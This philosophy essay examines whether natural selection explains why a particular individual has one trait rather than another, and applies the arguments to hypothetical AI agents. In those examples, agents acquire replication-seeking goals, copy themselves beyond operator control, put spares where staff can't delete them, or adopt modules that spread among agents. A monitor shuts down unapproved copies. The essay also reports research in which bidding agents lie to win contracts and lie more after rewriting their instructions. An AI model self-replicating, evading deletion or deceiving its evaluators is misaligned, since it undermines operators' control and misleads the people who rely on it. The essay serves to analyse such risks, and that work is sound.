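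Locked copies work rather like the balls that Neander's lottery keeps. Even if a very fit program designs poor successors, some copies of the program itself survive, and their line keeps growing at the same high rate. The proof takes any level of fitness a little below the maximum. Sooner or later some program above that level appears and leaves a locked line, which grows faster than programs at that level do. The rest of the population falls towards zero as a share of the total, because less fit programs grow too slowly and the fitter unlocked ones keep losing part of their offspring to locked lines.

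The theorem predicts how fit the population will become, but not which goals its programs will have. Two programs with different goals can have the same fitness, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between them. It also doesn't determine which designs are possible, because the highest reachable fitness depends on what the programs can design.

Harris applies the result to deception. Suppose a program's fitness is the sum of a part from real ability and a part from deceiving the people who judge it, and that these parts vary independently when programs design successors. Under the same locking and limit conditions, the population approaches the highest reachable value of both, so people who reward deception by mistake will get as much of it as the programs can design. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tests rather than human judgement. This would remove the pressure to deceive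 judges, though programs might still find ways to cheat the tests.

In this model, deception takes over because people mistakenly reward it, but the first deceptive program exists because another program designed it. If no program could design a deceptive successor, rewarding deception would have no effect. And if a program designed one before anyone had rewarded deception, later rewards couldn't explain why it did.

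Harris lists many things this simple model leaves out. Its programs don't communicate, combine their code or form alliances. They also can't change how they design successors in response to what people do, and this omission matters most for the origin of goals. A real AI agent that learned of a rule rewarding copies could write a replication-seeking goal into its successor because of that rule, like the agent that adopts the goal to avoid deletion. A random mutation doesn't become more likely because it would be useful. If investigators found the rule in the designer's notes beside a plan to satisfy it, they would have good evidence that the designer chose the goal because of the rule.

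## Sober's family tree: whether the same individual could have had another trait

Sober's 1995 reply to Neander contains a family tree in which every organism has only one parent. Organism 2 has trait B and organism 3 has an alternative trait, G. Selection favours G, so organism 2 leaves no offspring, while organism 3 leaves two, organisms 4 and 5, which both inherit G.

Sober accepts that selection explains why organism 3 has two offspring and organism 2 has none, but he denies that it explains why organism 4 has G rather than B. If selection had favoured B, organism 3 might have died before reproducing, and organism 4 would never have existed. If organism 3 had reproduced anyway, organism 4 would still have inherited G from it. Organism 2 would probably have left offspring with B, but organism 4 would not have been one of them.

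Suppose, with invented numbers, that organism 4 has a 90% chance of being born if selection favours G and a 20% chance if selection favours B. At any birth there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a mutation turns G into B. If selection favours B instead of G, organism 4 is much less likely to exist, but if it does exist, it still has a 99.9% chance of having G. Witteveen notes that some defenders of the negative view state their test using probabilities like these.

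### The premise Sober left out

Birch sets out Sober's argument in steps, which run roughly as follows.

1. Selection for G over B helps explain why organism 4 has G rather than B only if organism 4 would have had B if selection had favoured B.
2. If selection had favoured B, organism 3 would either have left no offspring or have left offspring with the same traits as its actual ones.
3. So it isn't true that organism 4 would have had B if selection had favoured B.
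4. So selection for G over B doesn't help explain why organism 4 has G rather than B.

Birch objects to the opening premise, which states a general test for when a cause helps explain a contrast. Pust (2001), in *Natural Selection Explanation and Origin Essentialism*, points out that the premise about organism 3's offspring doesn't rule out that organism 4 could have been born to organism 2 instead and inherited B from it. Selection would then have made a difference to organism 4's trait by changing its parent.

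To close the gap, Sober has to add that organism 4 could not have had any parent except organism 3. This follows from origin essentialism, the thesis that an individual could not have had a different origin, including different parents. The philosopher Saul Kripke defended it in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). He held that, whoever Queen Elizabeth II's parents really were, no child of a different couple could have been her. She could still have led a very different life, and historians could still discover that her parents weren't who everyone thought.

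People don't always speak as if origin essentialism were true. Someone might say they would have been taller if their mother had married a taller man, though a different marriage would have produced different children. Pust suggests that some intuitions against the thesis come from thinking of the self as a non-physical thing that could be attached to one body or another. He adds that the thesis is harder to resist if it covers only organisms, which is all that evolutionary biology needs.

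Critics of the negative view, including Mohan Matthen and Patrick Forber, reply that a scientific account of selection shouldn't depend on intuitions about identity. But Pust points out that rejecting origin essentialism only removes one reason for thinking that organism 4 couldn't have had B, and doesn't establish the positive view. Witteveen adds that the critics would have to show that different selection would have caused the same individual to be born to different parents. Even if a thick-furred bear could have been born to thin-furred parents, selection for thin fur might have led to other bears being born instead.

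The same reasoning applies over many generations. Leaving aside genes that pass directly between organisms, different selection could change a bear's genes only by changing which of its ancestors survived and reproduced. But if any of those ancestors had failed to reproduce, this bear would never have existed. Helgeson (2012), in *Why you have one trait rather than another*, prefers the name "ancestor essentialism" because the argument needs only the claim that an individual couldn't have had different parents.

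### Two parents and many genes

Sober's organisms have one parent each, so replacing the parent changes an organism's whole origin. If an organism has two parents, selection can change one and leave the other in place. Matthen argued in 1999 that this makes a difference, using a case that Helgeson also describes. Every animal in it carries two copies of a gene that has two versions, b and B.

Suppose the numbered organisms are foxes, and a vixen with bb lives near two males, one with bb and one with BB. Selection favours bb, so the BB male dies and the vixen mates with the bb male. Their cub has bb. If selection had favoured BB, the BB male would have survived and mated with the vixen, and their cub would have had Bb. If that cub would have been the same individual, selection helps explain why it has bb rather than Bb.

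A cub needs more than the same mother to be the same individual. Pust points out that an animal's actual parents might both have had offspring with other partners. Suppose the vixen had a cub with the BB male, and the bb male had a cub with another vixen. If sharing one parent with the actual cub were enough, both of these cubs would be the actual cub, even though they are two different animals.

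In *Sex and selection*, Lewens (2001) objects that Matthen treats an organism as a receptacle into which different collections of genes could go. If the receptacle is only an abstract possibility of an organism, selection could explain individual traits in asexual species as well as sexual ones. A defender of the positive view might welcome that result, but would still have to say when two possibilities are possibilities for the same organism.

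Lewens argues that if the receptacle is a physical thing, it can only be an egg or a sperm. An egg exists before fertilisation, and selection may explain why it joins with a sperm carrying b rather than one carrying B. But explaining what happened to the egg isn't the same as explaining why the cub has its traits, because the cub didn't exist until the egg and sperm had joined.

Pust notes that Walsh's reply to Neander about traits that need several genes also relies on origin essentialism. In the two-gene example, suppose an organism inherits A2 from its only parent and gets B2 by mutation. Without earlier selection for A2, the parent might never have been born, and then this organism wouldn't exist. If the parent had still been born with A2 and reproduced, it would have passed on A2. Different selection could have left this organism without A2 only if it could have had a different parent,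 which origin essentialism denies.

### Where Neander's chain breaks

Neander reasons that selection explains the genes of earlier bears, and that those genes, through inheritance, explain this bear's thick fur. In a manuscript, Helgeson argues that such chains of explanation can fail when each link explains why one thing happened rather than another, and illustrates this with a runaway trolley.

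Suppose a trolley is heading for five workers. A bystander pulls a lever and sends it down another track, where it kills one worker. Pulling the lever explains why one worker died rather than five. The worker's death explains why there was a funeral rather than none. But pulling the lever doesn't explain why there was a funeral rather than none, because if the bystander had done nothing, there would have been five funerals.

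The chain breaks because its two links compare the worker's death with different alternatives, five other people dying in the case of the lever and nobody dying in the case of the funeral.

Helgeson argues that Neander's chain has the same fault if origin essentialism is true. Different selection could have produced a past population without genes for thick fur, but only by removing some of this bear's ancestors, in which case this bear wouldn't exist. For this bear to have inherited thin fur, all its ancestors would have had to exist but lack those genes. The two links seem to connect because the phrase "earlier bears lacked the genes" describes both situations.

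Without origin essentialism, the two links might connect. But anyone who says they do has to explain what would make a bear in the alternative history this same bear.

### The positive view needs a theory of identity too

Helgeson argued in 2015 that identity is as much a problem for Sober's opponents as for Sober's side. Many participants had treated it as a problem only for Sober's side. To show that selection explains why a particular bear has thick fur rather than thin fur, his opponents need an alternative history in which selection was different and that same bear had thin fur. They must then explain why it would be the same bear.

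People usually make such judgements without noticing. Helgeson took the subway to work and arrived at 9:00. If he had walked, he would have arrived at about 9:30, and nobody doubts that he would still have been the same person. But it would be absurd for him to say that he arrived at 9:00 rather than 9:30 because he woke up that morning, on the grounds that his colleague Charlotte would have arrived at 9:30 if he had died in the night. The person arriving at 9:30 would then have been someone else.

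Helgeson thinks that physical and psychological continuity guides most of these judgements. In the history where he walks to work, the person walking is continuous with the person who got up that morning, before the two histories divided. Continuity can identify him here because he was already alive when they divided.

Tracing an animal back through its life to a point that both histories share doesn't work for evolution, because the histories divide before the animal is born. Suppose selection starts to favour thin fur a hundred generations before a thin-furred bear is born. Tracing that bear's life back takes us only to its birth, so we never reach an animal that exists in both histories. Even a gap of one generation causes this problem. In Sober's family tree, selection acts on organisms 2 and 3, and organism 4's life begins only afterwards.

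The negative view needs a theory of identity that gives a necessary condition for being organism 4, and origin essentialism does. The positive view needs a sufficient condition, one that guarantees that an organism with different genes in another history is still organism 4. Origin essentialism doesn't provide this, because siblings have the same parents without being the same individual.

Helgeson is right that both sides rely on claims about identity, but the positive view has less support for its claims. Sober's defenders can draw on an established, though disputed, thesis, while their opponents, according to Helgeson, have offered little more than a brief suggestion by Matthen.

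### Are the two sides answering different questions?

Helgeson suggests that some defenders of the positive view may want to know only why a bear has thick fur, not why that same bear has thick fur rather than thin fur. They may then need no theory of identity, but they also wouldn't be contradicting Sober, whose question includes the comparison.

Their examples give this reading some support. Neander asks why people have opposable thumbs, Matthen asks why people have eyes, and Bence Nanay asks why cats have sharp teeth, all without naming an alternative. Helgeson (2013), in *What selection can and cannot explain*, had already argued that Nanay addresses a different question from Sober's and so does not answer him.

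The reading fits Neander less well. Pust quotes her describing her disagreement with Sober as one over the question of why people have opposable thumbs rather than some other trait. He takes this as clear evidence that she meant to answer Sober's question. Helgeson agrees that she mentions the contrast, but thinks she plays it down in her arguments. He also counts Matthen and Birch as exceptions who take the contrast seriously, so the proposal can't settle the whole dispute.

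Dropping the comparison also makes it too easy to explain a trait. According to one simple argument for the positive view, past selection helps explain why an organism exists, and whatever helps explain why it exists helps explain why it has each of its traits. Birch shows that, by this argument, if an appendix helped someone's ancestors survive, selection for the appendix would help explain why that person has opposable thumbs. Similarly, an agent's skill at logging in to servers would help explain every goal it has, because without that skill it might not be running.

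### An agent copied with one edit

Sober's family tree has a close parallel among AI agents, although applying his argument to them is an inference. Suppose a company runs a bookkeeping agent on a server in Leeds, and an employee copies its weights, instructions, memory and software to a server in Lyon. In the Lyon copy, the employee changes one sentence of the instructions, replacing an instruction to stop when the accounts are finished with one to keep copies of the agent running whatever happens. The Lyon agent now has a replication-seeking goal.

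The Leeds agent leaves no copies. The Lyon agent copies itself to Porto and Turin with the edited sentence intact. Investigators find the Porto agent and ask why that particular agent has the goal instead of lacking it.

The Leeds agent corresponds to organism 2, the Lyon agent to organism 3, and the Porto and Turin agents to organisms 4 and 5. Suppose the company had shut down agents that copied themselves and set up more copies of the Leeds agent. The Lyon agent might then never have made the Porto agent. But if the Lyon agent had made the Porto agent before being shut down, the Porto agent would still have received the edited sentence.

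The server in Porto might instead have held a copy of the Leeds agent, which lacks the goal. But a server is a receptacle in Lewens's sense, and the fact that it might have held a different agent doesn't show that the Porto agent itself might have lacked the goal.

So far, "the Porto agent" has meant something that began when the Lyon agent copied itself to Porto, but the phrase could mean other things. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) compares answers to a related question, which is what the relevant subject is when people talk to a language model. One candidate is the model itself, specified by its weights and architecture. Another is a physical instance, a particular processor running the model at a given time. A third is a virtual instance, the model as it takes part in a single conversation, whatever hardware it runs on. Philosophers writing on this have tended to favour the virtual instance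 or something like it.

The paper adds two candidates based on personas, the characters a model takes on, such as a helpful assistant. A model's later training and its instructions both shape its persona. If an agent's identity depends partly on its persona, changing a sentence in its instructions could produce a different agent with the same weights.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for what AI agents do, proposes counting agents by looking for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires. It also describes cases that make counting difficult. An agent might begin as one version of Claude and later receive updated weights, a modified prompt and a new conversation. Someone copying an agent might copy only the weights, the weights and the prompt, or the whole conversation so far.

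The table lists four things the investigators could mean by "this agent". In this example, selection acts when the Lyon agent leaves copies and the Leeds agent leaves none. The answers in the table are inferences from the example and the arguments about organisms, not findings from the works on AI identity.

| What "this agent" means | Did it exist before selection acted? | Could it have had another goal? |
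|---|---|---|
| The running process in Porto | No. It began as a copy of the Lyon agent. | Yes, if the copying had changed its instructions. Different selection alone would not have given it another goal. |
| The model's weights | Yes. They were already in use in Leeds. | Yes, with other instructions. In Leeds they ran without this goal. |
| The weights with instructions and memory | The edited version already existed in Lyon, apart from anything added to its memory later. | Not if its exact contents define it. Perhaps, if it can survive an edit. |
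| The whole lineage, from Leeds through Lyon to Porto | Yes, in part. Its Leeds and Lyon members existed. | Yes. Its first member lacked the goal, and later members might have lacked it too. |

Sober's argument fits the running process best. A process starts at a particular time on a particular machine, and it is natural to say that a different launch would have produced a different process. The table leaves out changes made to an agent while it runs, which could alter the goal of an existing process.

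If "this agent" means the weights, the question has no single answer. The same weights can run with the goal in Porto and without it in Leeds at the same time, so it would be misleading to say that they have it or lack it. They resemble Lewens's egg, which exists before it joins with one sperm or another. Selection may explain why more copies of the weights run with the edited sentence than with the original, but this doesn't change the weights. The answer would be different if the goal were in the weights themselves, since retraining would have to change them to remove it.

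Origin matters less for the combination of weights, instructions and memory, because its contents define it. If an agent downloads its model for the new machine instead of sending its own weights, but the file, instructions and memory are identical, the combination is the same. This makes origin essentialism hard to defend for the combination.

But giving up origin essentialism doesn't help the positive view. If the exact contents define the agent, an agent with the original sentence in its instructions would be a different agent. So this agent could not have lacked the sentence that gives it the goal, however selection had gone. This illustrates Pust's point that the positive view doesn't follow from the falsity of origin essentialism.

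A looser definition would let the agent remain the same individual after some edits. *How to Count AIs* suggests checking whether the beliefs and desires still form the same coherent bundle. The Leeds and Lyon agents share nearly all their memory, which is a reason to say they have the same bundle. But the edit changes what the Lyon agent tries to bring about across many situations, which counts against this.

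The lineage is the only case in the table where selection plausibly explains why a particular thing has the goal rather than lacking it. If starting with the Leeds agent is enough to make it the same lineage, different selection could have continued it through unedited copies, and its latest member would have lacked the goal.

Sober can accept this, because a lineage, like a population, can come to have a different goal when one agent replaces another. Pust makes a related point about populations. A mathematical set couldn't have had different members, so if a population were a set, different selection would have produced a different population. Selection can explain why this population has its mix of traits only if the same population could have contained other individuals. Likewise, selection can explain why a lineage has its goal only if the same lineage could have contained other agents.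 That explanation still doesn't show that the agent now running in Porto could have lacked its goal.

### One earlier agent and two later ones

Copying might seem to give the positive view the continuity that Helgeson found missing in animals. A newborn bear doesn't remember its mother's life, but the Porto agent starts with the Lyon agent's memory, which includes the Leeds agent's memory up to the day of the edit. Someone could therefore trace the Porto agent back to the Leeds agent, which existed before selection acted, and say that this same agent could have kept its original instructions.

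But the Leeds agent may keep running after the employee copies it. If the copying happens on Tuesday, then by Friday there are two agents, one in Leeds and one in Lyon, both continuous with Monday's agent. If continuity were enough for identity, each would be Monday's agent, so they would be the same agent as each other. They aren't, since one can stop while the other runs and only one has the replication-seeking goal.

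Pust objects that sharing one parent with the actual cub can't make a possible cub the same individual, because two different cubs could each share a parent with it. Likewise, being continuous with the Monday agent can't be enough to make a later agent the same one, because several later agents could be continuous with the Monday agent.

If the Leeds agent keeps running throughout, it seems reasonable to call it the original and the Lyon agent new. But suppose the employee pauses the agent, puts identical copies on two new servers and deletes the one on the old server. Neither copy then has a better claim to be the original. *How to Count AIs* raises this problem of branching and treats the identity of AI agents as unsolved.

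Another response is that an agent survives copying only if it has a single successor. Whether the agent in Lyon is the Monday agent would then depend on whether someone had deleted the one in Leeds, even if the agent in Lyon were the same either way. Anyone who thinks an agent's identity depends only on its own parts and history will find this hard to accept.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit discussed people dividing in two and argued that identity matters less than continuity, which one person could have with two later people. On his approach, the investigators would instead ask why a successor of the Monday agent with the goal, rather than one without it, is running in Porto. Selection can help answer that, because the edited successor left copies and the unedited one didn't. But this compares one successor with another, and Sober already accepts explanations of that kind.

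Someone who sends two queries to an AI agent may also be unable to tell whether they reached the same agent or two separate instances. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that language model agents aren't normal agents, discusses this problem for the simplest kind, which calls a model repeatedly without memory or tools and can give different outputs for the same prompt.

The investigators in Porto may have more evidence. They might be able to use copying logs to trace the Porto agent to Lyon, and compare the instructions to find which sentence changed after Leeds. But they could agree on every copy and edit and still disagree about whether the Lyon agent was the Leeds agent with a new goal or a new agent that had that goal from the start.

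## Birch's dark moth: which causes count in explaining one trait rather than another

Birch grants for the sake of argument that organism 4 in Sober's family tree couldn't have had a different parent, and that Sober's reasoning extends to organisms with two parents and to traits that need many genes. He objects to Sober's test. Under that test, selection helps explain why organism 4 has G rather than B only if organism 4 would have had B under different selection.

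The general test is that C rather than C* helps explain E rather than E* only if E* would have happened had C* happened. It often works well. For instance, Maria's car being at the garage helps explain why she didn't drive to work, and she would have driven if it hadn't been there.

But suppose a traveller is stuck in London rather than in Paris because leaves are blocking the line in London and the train drivers in Paris are on strike. Either obstacle alone would have kept the traveller in London, so removing just one would have made no difference. Neither obstacle passes the test, so neither helps explain why the traveller isn't in Paris, although together they are the whole reason.

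### The moth whose parents might have been pale

Birch argues that the same thing often happens in biology. In his example, a moth is dark because it inherited a gene for dark colour from its parents. Selection against pale moths was so strong that pale parents would have died before they could breed. The moth's colour then depends on its parents' genes and on selection as follows.

| | Strong selection against pale moths | No selection against pale moths |
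|---|---|---|
| Parents have the dark gene | The moth is dark (what happened) | The moth is dark |
| Parents have the pale gene | The moth is never born | The moth is pale |

If the parents had carried the pale gene and nothing else had changed, the moth would not have existed, so it isn't true that it would have been pale. The test therefore implies that the parents' genes don't help explain why the moth is dark rather than pale. That is absurd, because inheritance is the obvious explanation, and the negative view itself relies on it.

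Selection also fails the test, because the moth would still have been dark without it. But if the test wrongly rules out the parents' genes, it gives little reason to rule out selection.

### Starting from the other outcome

Birch needs a better test, and he takes one from *Depth* (2008) by the philosopher Michael Strevens. The simple test changes one cause and asks whether the other outcome follows. Strevens works in the opposite direction:

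1. Explain why the actual outcome happened, using only true claims about its causes.
2. Build the most plausible story in which the other outcome happens instead, keeping to the facts except where the story needs something to be different.
3. List the events that had to differ, which Strevens calls switching events. Each must also play a part in the explanation of the actual outcome.

The switching events explain why one outcome happened rather than the other. Witteveen describes an example of Strevens's in which Rasputin's murderers drowned him rather than throwing him into a volcano. For them to have used a volcano, there would have had to be a volcano nearby and no river. So they drowned him rather than throwing him into a volcano because there was a river nearby and no volcano.

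The traveller can reach Paris only if the line is clear and the drivers are working, so both obstacles count. Similarly, the moth can be pale only if its parents have the pale gene and live long enough to breed. The parents' genes count, as they should, but so does the selection that would have killed pale parents.

This doesn't mean that every kind of sorting explains the traits of the things sorted. For Sam to read at first-grade level, his earlier lessons would have to have gone differently, but the school's admission test could stay the same, and he would fail it. So on Strevens's procedure, as on Sober's view, the test doesn't explain Sam's reading level.

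### Two genes and a valley between them

Birch then applies the procedure to a population of organisms that each have one parent and one copy of each of two genes. One gene has versions A and a, and the other has B and b. The population begins with an organism that has AB. Mutations produce some organisms with Ab and some with aB, but these are less fit and their lines die out. Three generations later every organism has AB, including one that Birch calls O6.

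Why does O6 have AB rather than ab? In the most plausible scenario in which it has ab, one mutation occurs in an ancestor and the other further down the same line. Under the actual selection, that line would have ended after the first mutation. The scenario therefore requires different selection as well as different mutations, and both are switching events.

The result depends on which story is most plausible. If organisms with Ab left only slightly fewer offspring than the rest, O6's ancestor could easily have had Ab and reproduced anyway. The story would then need the mutations but no change in selection. It would also need no change in selection if both mutations could easily happen at a single birth. Birch accordingly says that selection will typically be relevant when three conditions hold:

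- The actual trait is common in the population.
- Selection would act strongly against the forms between the actual trait and the alternative.
- The alternative could not plausibly have arisen without those intermediate forms.

His examples include why a particular insect looks like a stick rather than a leaf and why a particular bat has fur rather than feathers. A bat's lineage would have to pass through many unfit forms to evolve feathers.

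Birch thinks the conditions matter most for explaining why an individual suits its surroundings, as the polar bear suits the Arctic. For example, we might ask why a chameleon suits its environment rather than a very different one. The alternative would almost always have required different selection, because the actual environment selects against changes that would make the animal suit it less.

### A bookkeeping agent and a monitor

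None of this work is about AI agents, but the procedure applies to them too. Suppose a company has a bookkeeping agent in each of its twenty offices. Every month, each agent starts a successor and passes on its notes, and the successor's goals depend on those notes. All twenty agents have the goal of closing the month's accounts.

An agent could acquire a replication-seeking goal only through three changes to the notes: an instruction to keep a spare copy in case of a crash, an instruction to put the spare where staff can't delete it, and an instruction to treat keeping copies as more important than the accounts. Each change has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring when an agent passes on its notes, so all three would occur together only once in a billion times. The company also runs a monitor that shuts down any agent with an unapproved spare copy before it can start a successor.

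On Birch's account, the monitor helps explain why the agent in the Bristol office has the goal of closing the accounts rather than a replication-seeking goal, even if the monitor has never shut anything down in Bristol. All of Birch's conditions hold. For the agent to have a replication-seeking goal, the changes would have had to build up over several months, and the monitor would have had to be missing or much less strict. Otherwise the monitor would have ended the line at the first spare copy.

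Suppose that staff can edit the agents' instructions, and that adding one sentence is enough to give an agent a replication-seeking goal. Then the most plausible way for an agent to have the goal is that someone in Bristol adds the sentence this morning. This requires no change to earlier agents or to how the monitor works. The monitor might shut the agent down tonight, but the agent would already have had the goal. So the agent lacks the goal because nobody added the sentence, and selection is not part of the explanation.

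Whether selection explains an agent's goal can also depend on which alternative goal it is compared with, even when the agent and its history stay the same. Suppose again that nobody can edit the instructions, and that a single harmless note would give the Bristol agent the goal of chasing late payments instead of closing the accounts. The monitor ignores notes of that kind, so it doesn't help explain why the agent has its goal rather than the goal of chasing late payments. On Birch's account, though, it does help explain why the agent has its goal rather than a replication-seeking one.

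Cheng (2025), in *Organismic Traits and the Explanatory Scope of Natural Selection*, likewise argues that whether selection explains a trait depends partly on the alternative being considered. Someone could also ask why this organism with this trait exists at all. That question is easy to answer on the positive view, since different selection could have prevented the organism from existing. Cheng considers both kinds of question legitimate, but agrees with Witteveen that Birch hasn't shown that selection answers the narrower question of why the organism has this trait rather than another.

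### Taking the moth's existence for granted

Witteveen, in the most detailed reply to Birch, denies that the moth is like the traveller. Birch says that two separate causes each guaranteed that the moth would not be pale, but Witteveen finds this ambiguous. If it means that the moth exists and is dark, the parents' genes alone determine this, as the top row of the table shows. If it means that there is no moth, pale genes don't guarantee that, because without selection pale parents would have had a pale moth.

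Birch could answer that he means either outcome. The comparison would then hold, because dark genes and strong selection are each enough to rule out a pale moth, just as the leaves and the strike are each enough to rule out arriving in Paris.

Witteveen's other objection is harder to answer. Anyone who asks why the moth is dark rather than pale assumes that the moth exists. The traveller with only one obstacle removed is still in London, one of the two places in the question, but a moth that was never born is neither dark nor pale. If we consider only cases in which the moth exists, pale parents would have had a pale moth, so the parents' genes pass the simple test after all, while selection still fails it.

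Witteveen makes the same objection to the two-gene case. The mutations make a difference to whether O6 has AB or ab. The change in selection only ensures that O6 exists in the alternative story, so in his view it isn't a switching event. He argues that a fuller explanation that included it would be two explanations, one of why O6 exists and one of why it has AB given that it exists, and Sober already accepts that selection belongs in the first.

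A further argument supports Birch's side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that O6's parent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being born with Ab. If parents with Ab were as likely to have O6 as parents with AB, then O6's parent would have Ab in about one in 1,000 of the possible histories that include O6. If selection makes parents with Ab a hundred times less likely to have O6, then O6's parent has Ab in about one in 100,000 of those histories. So even if we take O6's existence for granted, selection affects how likely O6 is to have inherited b.

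Sober could reply that this is prediction rather than explanation, as with Sam's place in the reading room. Selection removes most of the histories in which O6's parent had Ab, which improves our prediction about O6, but it doesn't change that parent's genes.

Birch is right that a cause can matter to a contrast even when changing it alone wouldn't have produced the other outcome, as the traveller example shows. Witteveen doesn't defend the simple test for such cases. He argues only that selection is still irrelevant under a test that allows for them. Birch also describes a question that selection does help answer, namely what would have had to be different for O6 to exist and have ab. The company in the example would have good reason to ask that question about its agents, and an answer that left out the monitor would be a poor one. But Birch hasn't refuted the negative view of Sober's question,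 because that question takes the individual's existence as given. McLoone (2022), in *Natural Selection's Explanatory Scope*, still lists the explanation of individual traits among the open debates about selection.

### Is it still the same organism?

Helgeson has a different objection, which is that Birch's alternative story has to contain O6 itself, not just some organism with ab. Choosing the most plausible story doesn't determine which of the parent's possible offspring would be O6.

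Witteveen finds this objection puzzling, because Birch accepts everything that the negative view assumes about identity. Birch's story keeps O6's ancestors and changes only their genes and the selection they faced. The gap that Helgeson points to affects both sides. Anyone who says that inheritance explains why the moth is dark rather than pale must suppose that the same moth could have inherited the pale gene. If that makes no sense, the question has no answer, so the negative view can't answer it with inheritance.

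The objection still matters for the Bristol agent. If someone adds a sentence to its instructions while it is running, we can identify it by its history up to that moment, which is the same whether or not they add the sentence. In the story with three changes to the notes, the histories divide months before the Bristol agent starts. We could still identify it as the agent that starts in the Bristol office in the same month, at the end of the same chain of copies, but someone who identifies agents by their memory would disagree. So it is easiest to say that the agent is the same one in the case of the added sentence, where selection plays no part in explaining its goal.

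## Agents altered while they run: instructions borrowed, rewritten or trained in

In Sober's family tree, selection acts before organism 4 is born, so different selection changes which organisms are born rather than what any of them is like. But organisms also acquire traits during their lives, and agents acquire them while they run. An agent that has been running since Monday may borrow an instruction on Thursday. That same agent could have lacked the instruction, because it ran without it until Thursday.

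Cheng bases his main objection to the negative view on cases like this. He accepts Sober's reading of the question and thinks the earlier objections fail, but argues that the negative view is still false as a claim about all organisms.

One of his cases is an animal that acquires a microbe after birth. The microbe comes in two competing types, each of which gives the animal a different trait. One type has beaten the other, so the animal carries the winner and has the trait that goes with it. If selection had favoured the other type, the same animal would probably have acquired that one instead. Selection among the microbes therefore helps explain why the animal has this trait rather than the other, and it passes even the simple test that Birch rejects. (The animal's ancestors must have bred as they did whichever microbe won, or the animal might not have existed.)

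Lewens and McLoone had already seen that a trait can depend on an organism's surroundings, which selection can change. They therefore restricted the negative view to the claim that selection doesn't explain why an individual has the genes it has rather than others.

Cheng answers with the example of bacteria, which can pass genes directly to each other as well as to their offspring. Suppose a bacterium gets a gene from a neighbour of a different species. The neighbour had the gene because the gene had helped that species for many generations. If selection had removed the gene from that species, the bacterium would not have received it. None of the bacterium's own ancestors had the gene, so its birth would have been the same either way.

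McLoone had answered a similar example by saying that a bacterium without the borrowed gene would be a different bacterium, and that such transfers are special cases. Neither reply is convincing. As Cheng points out, nobody regards a virus that inserts genes into a bacterium as the bacterium's parent, and microbes exchange genes often. Origin essentialism concerns only where an individual came from, so it allows the individual to change afterwards.

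Cheng's remaining case is an invented male mouse that has only daughters. A male's sperm normally carry either an X chromosome, which produces daughters, or a Y, which produces sons. This mouse has a gene on his X chromosome that stops sperm without the gene from developing, so none of his mature sperm carry a Y. Biologists have found similar genes in fruit flies and usually treat them as a case of selection among genes. Cheng argues that this selection explains one of the mouse's own traits, having only daughters.

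Sober can answer this case more easily. The mouse is like the reading room, and his sperm are like the children in it. Sorting explains why all his sperm carry an X, but it doesn't turn a sperm with a Y into one with an X. The case is unusual only because the sorted population is inside one individual, so a fact about the population is also a fact about him. Something similar happens when developers train a model by sorting its outputs.

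### A module that spread among other agents

Cheng doesn't discuss AI, but an agent can borrow instructions much as a bacterium borrows genes. Suppose a travel company starts a booking agent on Monday, and the agent's server crashes on Thursday. After the restart, the agent asks for a better way to cope with crashes on a message board where agents exchange modules, which are blocks of text that an agent can add to its standing instructions. It adopts the module of the first agent that replies.

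The agents on the board carry one of two modules. The "copies" module tells an agent to keep copies of itself running on other machines, whatever else it is doing. The "restart" module tells it to save its work and ask its operator for a restart. Three weeks ago, 50 agents carried each. Since then crashes have been frequent, and each week an agent with the copies module has left two copies while an agent with the restart module has left one. Now 400 carry the copies module and 50 the restart module. If every agent is equally likely to reply first, the Ghent agent has an 89% chance of adopting the copies module.

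The agent does adopt the copies module, and from then on it tries to keep copies of itself running in all sorts of situations, so it now has a replication-seeking goal. If hosting companies had shut down agents that ran extra copies, the numbers would have been reversed. The travel company would still have started the same agent from the same files on Monday, but on Thursday that agent would have had only an 11% chance of adopting the module.

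In the Ghent case, selection among other agents raises this agent's own chance of getting the goal from 11% to 89%, whereas selection didn't make the copying error more likely in agent 57. Sober could fairly call the adoption development, since it changes the agent. But what the agent adopted depended on what selection had left available, so an explanation that cited only Thursday's message would be incomplete.

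The explanation works only if the agent's choice depended on how common the modules were. If an engineer had read both modules and installed the copies module because she liked it, she would have done the same even if only 50 agents had carried it. Selection would then matter only if it had removed the module altogether. The investigators would also need to check that the Ghent agent doesn't descend from agents that carried either module. If it does, the company might not have had that agent to start under different selection, and Sober's original argument applies again.

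A module can also spread without helping the agents that carry it. Some symbiotic microbes are parasites, and a module might likewise spread because agents readily adopt it, even though it makes them crash more often. That would still be selection among modules, and it could explain why the Ghent agent has its goal. But it would be wrong to say the agent has the goal because the goal helped earlier agents.

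Cheng's examples therefore refute the negative view as a claim about every trait of every individual. They are consistent with the narrower claim that selection among an individual's own ancestors doesn't explain why it started life with one trait rather than another. The narrower claim applies to the Porto agent, which had the edited sentence from the moment the Lyon agent copied itself, but not to the Ghent agent.

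### An agent that rewrites its own instructions

An agent can also change its instructions without borrowing new ones. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied this in a simulated market where two agents compete for a contract. In one of their 50 scenarios, a client with a clothing brand wants an online shop built within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days. The other needs only 10 days but would charge at least $6,500. Neither can meet both conditions, so each has a reason to lie.

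GPT-4o plays the client and chooses a winner based on what the bidders say. It also plays an auditor, which compares each statement with the bidder's true costs and abilities and counts the falsehoods. Human experts who reviewed 50 sessions agreed with GPT-4o's choice of winner 96% of the time.

After a session, the bidding agent learns whether it won and what the client thought. It then analyses the result and rewrites its own instructions. In the neutral version of the experiment, the agent is asked to reflect on how it could have done better, with no mention of deception. It rewrites its instructions only once, and its weights don't change.

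Ying and colleagues tested six leading models of late 2025. The table gives their results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade lying.

| Model | Contracts won before rewriting | Contracts won after | Turns with a falsehood before | Turns with a falsehood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% | 48% | 64% | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% | 40% | 36% | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 36% | 54% | 70% |
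| Qwen3-Max-Preview | 8% | 44% | 52% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 4% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Kimi K2 | 2% | 32% | 44% | 56% |

The agents that Ying and colleagues studied were already lying in most sessions, and rewriting made this more common. Each model told at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of its sessions before rewriting and in 90% to 98% afterwards. Ying and colleagues nonetheless describe the deception as emerging spontaneously.

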